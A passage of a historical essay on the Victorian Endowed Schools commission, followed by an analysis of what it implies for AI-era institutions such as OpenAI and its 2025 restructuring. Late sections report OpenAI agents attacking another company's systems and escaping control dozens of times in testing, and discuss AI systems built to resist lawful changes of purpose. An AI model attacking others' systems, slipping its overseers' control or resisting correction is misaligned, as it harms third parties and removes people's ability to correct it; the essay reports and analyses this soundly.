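The anger went back to a promise Forster made when he introduced the bill in 1869. He told the Commons that well-managed schools "need fear nothing" from it, and it passed its second reading without a vote. A select committee then rejected, by 18 to 2, an amendment that would have let the commissioners remove governors only if they had abused their trust. A. J. Beresford Hope, who voted with the majority, said in 1873 that he had relied on Forster's word. The danger had been raised publicly, since Hansard records that the Duke of Richmond warned the Lords in July 1869 that clause 10 would let the commissioners abolish the government of Christ's Hospital, a famous London charity school. The commissioners had read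 the Act correctly, but their opponents still had some reason to feel misled.

### Results

The commissioners worked faster than any earlier body but still dealt with only a small part of the problem. Fletcher (1980), in *What was achieved*, a chapter of *Feminists and Bureaucrats*, reports that in five years they made schemes for barely more than a tenth of the 3,000 endowments within their remit. At that rate the rest would have taken until about 1920. They still made far more schemes than the Charity Commission had managed through Parliament. A simple, unopposed case took at least a year and a difficult one at least two. The Bristol endowments took from 1870 to 1875.

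The schemes provided for 130 secondary schools for boys, 47 for girls and one for both. Girls' schools were just over a quarter of the total, although the endowments had done very little for girls before. The money for girls' schools usually had to come from other beneficiaries. When the Midland Railway paid £91,000 for land in St Pancras that belonged to Aldenham School, in Hertfordshire, the commissioners gave £20,000 of it to two girls' schools in north London and more than £30,000 to other schools. Aldenham's headmaster called this "a violent act of confiscation".

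D. R. Fearon, an official who had worked on the Taunton inquiry, told a select committee in 1886 that attendance at schools reformed under new schemes had risen from about 13,000 pupils in 1868 to 27,000 in 1883. He gave no comparison with schools that had been left alone, so some of the growth may reflect rising demand rather than the reforms.

### Did the reform take from the poor?

Salisbury charged that the commissioners took money left to the poor and gave it to the middle classes. Lyttelton had more or less admitted this when he said that the middle class would get "the lion's share" of certain endowments. He explained in 1871 that he should have spoken of secondary education rather than the middle class, and that the lower middle class had until then gained least from endowments.

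The commissioners' best argument came from the Elementary Education Act of 1870, which made elementary schooling a public responsibility. Henry Fawcett, a Liberal MP and economist, applied it to Emanuel Hospital. If the charity spent £2,000 a year on elementary teaching, it would save local ratepayers the same amount. The poor paid about a fifth of the rates, so they would get £400 of the benefit and richer people the other £1,600. Spending the money on secondary education would give poor children something that the rates did not already provide.

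This is a good argument about teaching, but Emanuel Hospital also gave its pupils a home. The commission's opponents pointed out that the public alternative for a destitute child was the workhouse school. Cairns added that Parliament had meant the 1870 Act to fill a gap in elementary education, and that the commissioners were widening that gap by removing existing schools.

The commissioners' answer also assumed that poor children could use the scholarships, but in the Norfolk village of Scarning they could not. The school there had taught reading, writing and arithmetic free. In 1882, after the Charity Commission had taken over the work, a new scheme required the school to charge fees and fund three scholarships of at least £25 a year for higher education elsewhere. A petition against the plan had 276 signatures, but no MP took it up. When the governors introduced a fee of a penny a week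 in 1883, many villagers withdrew their children and ran their own school for a year or more. In 1887 the rector, Augustus Jessopp, a former headmaster, told a select committee that nobody had ever received one of the scholarships. There was no suitable school within walking distance, and £25 would not pay for a boarding school.

The reform therefore redistributed money, but the winners and losers did not divide neatly into middle class and poor. Girls gained, as did able children in towns with a good secondary school nearby. Poor children lost out if they needed free board or lived far from such a school.

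### The end of the commission

Parliament renewed the power in August 1873, but only until the end of 1874, and for contested schemes only until mid-August 1874. The *Endowed Schools Act 1873* also made concessions to the commission's critics. It exempted elementary schools with endowments of £100 a year or less, widened the protection for religious foundations, and required "due regard" for people of a particular "class in life". Unopposed schemes no longer had to go before Parliament, but governors, a borough council or twenty local ratepayers could insist that a scheme go before both Houses. This gave local ratepayers a formal part in the process for the first time.

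The Conservatives won the election of 1874 and abolished the commission that summer. Hansard shows that their bill originally included a clause exempting some schools from the rules that opened governing bodies and headships to people outside the Church of England, but the *Endowed Schools Act 1874* as passed has no such clause. The Act removed Lyttelton and his colleagues from office on 31 December and gave their powers to the Charity Commission, which gained two extra commissioners. The power to rewrite a school's foundation survived almost intact. Parliament had objected mainly to Lyttelton's commissioners and how they had used it.

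The change of personnel still mattered. Fletcher (1976), in *The part played by civil servants in promoting girls' secondary education 1869-1902*, found that only 15 per cent of the schools the Charity Commission provided were for girls, compared with more than a quarter under Lyttelton. The Charity Commission had a more judicial tradition and no particular commitment to girls' education. This may not explain the whole difference, because Lyttelton's commission might have taken the easier cases first. According to Hansard, ministers told the Commons in 1878 that section 12 had run into practical difficulties.

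By the 1890s the larger problem was that old endowments could not support a national system of secondary schools, however well a commission reorganised them. County councils had begun to pay for technical education with public money. *The Bryce Report* (1895), from the Royal Commission on Secondary Education, discussed moving the Charity Commission's educational work to a new ministry. The Board of Education began to take over that work in 1900, and Fletcher dates the end of the Charity Commission's power over schools to 1903.

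The complaint about money taken from the poor continued after both commissions had ended. *The board of education*, a later account of the department, records that schemes under the Endowed Schools Acts had diverted many doles and other non-educational charities to education, mostly higher education. A committee recommended a power to return such endowments to non-educational purposes, but the government did not act.

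## How far the precedent applies to AI-era institutions

The Victorian history concerns land, almshouses and grammar schools, so applying it to AI requires inference. But AI raises both problems the Victorians faced. Advanced AI might one day tie an institution to its original purpose more tightly than any trust deed could. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has been in dispute since 2024 over whether it is departing from its original charitable purpose.

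### How AI could fix an institution's purpose

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in technically feasible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

"AGI and Lock-in" argues that AI could preserve an institution's purpose more fully than a written text can. A text records only a little of what its author thought, and later readers have to guess the rest. Nobody can now ask the Bible's authors, for example, about moral problems that new technology has created. An AI system could question an institution's founders at great length about hard cases, store the answers, and use them to judge situations the founders never imagined. If scientists learn to emulate whole human brains, later generations could even consult an emulation of a founder's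 mind. Computers could store all this for millions of years almost without error by comparing several copies and correcting any that differed.

The institution would then have to act on the purpose. Today it must rely on people, who have their own aims and who age and die. AGI systems could do all of that work instead. Their values might still shift as they learned, so Finnveden and his co-authors suggest precautions. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of a system with the original values. It could often reset the systems that do routine work, and have many copies vote so that random changes in their values cancel out. A very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values.

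These claims are about what is feasible, and the paper says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It treats the argument about storage as solid and the one about faithful execution as less certain, partly because nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI a chosen set of goals. Its evidence on ageing is mixed. It cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

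English endowments suggest that the deaths of trustees contributed to drift but did not end lock-in. Successors replaced trustees for three hundred years without the legal purpose changing, but their commitment to it faded, as Turgot had observed. An AI trustee that never had to be replaced might therefore prevent drift without reducing lock-in.

A preserved copy of a founder's mind could also take away the main method judges used to loosen old trusts, which was to ask what a sensible founder would have wanted. In the Campden case, the Court of Appeal could decide that schools fitted the spirit of Lady Campden's wishes better than cash because she could not contradict it. A copy of her mind might have told the judges that she still wanted the money handed out in the church porch.

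On the other hand, such a system would make fewer obvious mistakes. It would detect that a city had stopped executing prisoners and no longer needed shrouds for them. Victorian reformers relied on absurd cases of this kind to win support, and an institution that kept updating its methods in the service of a bad purpose would give its critics far fewer of them.

Catanzaro (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Dead Hands* that AI systems built from personal data could let people go on controlling their property and heirs after death. Modern reforms have weakened the rule against perpetuities and other limits on dead-hand control. Catanzaro wants lawmakers to reconsider these reforms because the reformers did not anticipate that a dead person's intentions could persist in software. Restoring the old rule would help with family fortunes but not with an AI system that ran a charity, because charities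 were always exempt from the rule's limit on how long a trust can last.

### OpenAI's purpose and the dispute over changing it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Rose Chan Loui, who writes on nonprofit law, quotes its legal purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding AI research. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it completely controlled, to raise money. Investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

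In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that supported work in health care, education and science. Chan Loui argued that this would abandon the nonprofit's purpose, because its main activity was overseeing how OpenAI developed AGI. She concluded that a court would have to approve the change and should apply cy-près. The American test she describes is looser than the Victorian one, because it covers purposes that have become wasteful or impracticable as well as those that have become impossible or unlawful.

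Only "impracticable" was arguable. OpenAI said that it could not raise enough money while the nonprofit was in charge. The terms of a $40 billion funding round in April 2025 supported this, since investors could take back $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Chan Loui countered with the view of experts who fear unrestrained AI development. They argued that OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which does not require OpenAI to build it first. That seems right as a reading of the words. OpenAI's best answer is that, in practice, a laboratory that falls far behind will have little say in how AGI turns out.

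OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its lawyers defended the new plan that month in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general about a petition from a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders. They wrote that the new company would have the same mission as the nonprofit and that OpenAI was not converting a charity into a business. They also denied that it had diverted charitable assets to private use, arguing that the nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019.

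If the purpose had not changed, cy-près did not apply. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the plan, points out that the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. If OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, investors will keep money that the old structure promised to the charity. OpenAI could make a change of that size without altering its stated purpose because the purpose is so broad. It is much harder to show that a company has stopped benefiting humanity than to see that a fund for shrouds was buying petticoats.

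### The 2025 agreements

Charity law has always needed someone to represent beneficiaries who cannot be listed. In Delaware, the attorney general does this. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the recapitalization plans for more than a year and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. On 28 October 2025, she announced that she would not object, in return for commitments.

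California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a parallel agreement. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the concessions ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit. But on safety and security, the agreements forbid OpenAI Group's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests.

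In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It judged that five had been kept and presumed that another eight had, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially breached and the other four as partly kept, uncertain or not yet due. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, adds that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September.

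| Commitment | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | In force, though OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In the company's charter; Not For Private Gain doubts that OpenAI follows it |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays |
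| At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board within a year | Met by Christiano's appointment; the other nine of the 11 sit on both boards |
| The company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Terms unpublished; no sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | No report by September, with the first due soon |

The safety committee's two delays are the best evidence that the arrangement has some force. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also testified that nobody had resisted the delays. The public still does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

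The OpenAI Foundation is very rich by the standards of any endowment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. Its grants that year came to about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of that wealth. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI's restructuring was only two months old. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is still less than 1 per cent of its end-2025 holdings.

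More important for oversight, the Foundation's wealth is a stake in the company it is supposed to restrain. If its safety committee holds back a profitable model, that may reduce the value of the Foundation's own endowment.

### Musk v. Altman and California's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, tried to enforce the purpose himself by suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for breach of charitable trust, among other claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), a victory could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and dismantle the for-profit business.

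OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing to bring the charity claim and that no charitable trust existed for him to enforce. *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) reported that the company also told the court he was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general.

The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk promised to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report of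 26 November on a separate antitrust case, mentions his May defeat but no ruling on an appeal.

The dispute over when OpenAI's alleged breach occurred shows why gradual drift from a mission is hard to litigate. As the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains, Musk said the breach was complete only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, while OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it created the for-profit business. An institution that drifts by small steps can always say that a critic should have sued over an earlier one, but a critic who sues over the first step will probably hear that nothing serious has happened yet.

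California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026), after OpenAI's experimental AI agents had attacked another company's systems. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which California could also use against a company with no charitable purpose. The complaint names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it oversees, but a court could rule on these grounds without deciding whether OpenAI has kept to its mission or the 2025 agreements.

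### Where the comparison holds

Parliament wanted to free charities from purposes that no longer made sense, whereas the attorneys general had to hold OpenAI to its existing purpose. Victorian reform offers little help with that task, because reformers put most of their effort into changing old purposes rather than enforcing them. Their strongest power, a commission's authority to rewrite any foundation, would have been dangerous in OpenAI's case, because the commission could have approved the 2024 plan without asking whether the old purpose had failed.

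The 1869 procedure for reforming endowments, with its public objections, local inquiries and review by Parliament, is a better model than the power to rewrite an endowment's terms. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described her agreement with OpenAI as "a long and intensive negotiation". Outsiders sent petitions, but the two sides settled the terms between themselves.

#### A state stronger than the institution

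Victorian charities mostly held land and investments that Parliament could reach, and they could not move abroad. Even so, the aldermen of the City of London delayed one school's reform for years. An ordinary charity today is at least as exposed to outside reform. When the High Court redirected the £600 million National Fund, its trustee could only appeal.

A company like OpenAI is harder for a state to keep within its reach than a Victorian endowment, because much of its value lies in staff and software that can move. California obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state. The attorneys general still had leverage because they could have objected to the restructuring, which OpenAI needed in order to keep its investors' money.

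*AGI and Lock-in* considers a much more extreme institution, one with AI systems working for it and no military or economic rival. No outside body could correct that institution because of its dominance. A parish charity run by AI systems would have no such dominance, so the courts could still seize its bank account.

#### Accessible records

Henry Brougham's commissioners and their successors took nearly twenty years to find out what England's charities were doing, but they could read the deeds and accounts. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval rights, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions it covers. California alleges that the company answered subpoenas about its security failures mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI may have a defence, but if the allegation is true, the state's attorney general learned less from OpenAI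 by subpoena than Victorian inspectors could learn from parish records.

An AI system could be easier to inspect than a human trustee. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that designers might build systems whose thoughts a supervisor can read directly. This would benefit whoever had access. The paper also describes an institution using such tools to detect doubts about its founding principles in its own AI systems.

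#### Trustees who obey

Victorian governors could fight a scheme, but they generally had to work under it once it became law, and the commissioners could replace them.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a similar power over its chief executive and used it to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and the employees, and a new board took over. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats this as the moment when commercial interests defeated the mission. OpenAI's lawyers say that nearly all the staff supported Altman and that this led to a stronger board. On either account, the board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep him out, because the company could not run without the people who objected.

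AI workers would remove that obstacle if they obeyed the board. But if they were designed to resist any change of purpose, they would create a worse one, since they might treat a lawful new scheme as drift and correct it. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for an institution that resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as a democratic vote. Parliament could wait until 1869 to change foundations of the 1590s because a trust deed has no means of preventing its own amendment, but designers would have to build the exception into an AI system before it was able to resist.

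Current AI systems are far from this kind of disciplined loyalty. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is a reason to doubt that AI systems would reliably carry out a new scheme, but it isn't evidence that they would keep following an old one.

### Who could capture a power of correction

The institution being corrected is the most likely to capture its overseer. The OpenAI Foundation depends on the company for staff and resources. According to Not For Private Gain, the two directors who joined in July 2026 sit on both boards and also run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the annual training that teaches directors to separate their two sets of duties. These arrangements don't prove that the directors favour shareholders, but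 they leave the directors with little independent help if they want to resist the company.

If only the attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose, enforcement depends on the interest and courage of two elected officials. A wider right to sue would reduce that dependence, but it would also let rivals sue. Musk owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers accused him of attacking the restructuring for commercial gain. California refused in April 2025 to let him sue in the state's name, which was a reasonable precaution. But the Victorians also restricted who could object, letting only a school's governors petition over the loss of local children's privileges, and poor families suffered as a result.

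When endowments are redirected, the government may want the money for itself, as Mill warned. The modern version is OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government a 5 per cent stake. Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI's contribution would come out of the Foundation's shares. OpenAI has not said, and there is no sign that it has decided to use those shares. But officials who have to protect a charity's assets may find it hard to refuse such a gift to the public.

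AI could make any of these captures harder to undo. Parliament got rid of the Endowed Schools commissioners in 1874 with a short Act, and the commission had always needed inspectors, clerks and ministers to carry out its decisions. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that regimes have often fallen when soldiers or officials stopped supporting them, and that loyal AI systems would remove this risk to a ruler. Such systems would also remove it for whoever captured a correcting body. The 1869 powers expired unless Parliament renewed them, but an expiry date would be a safeguard only if the AI systems exercising the powers stopped when the law required it.
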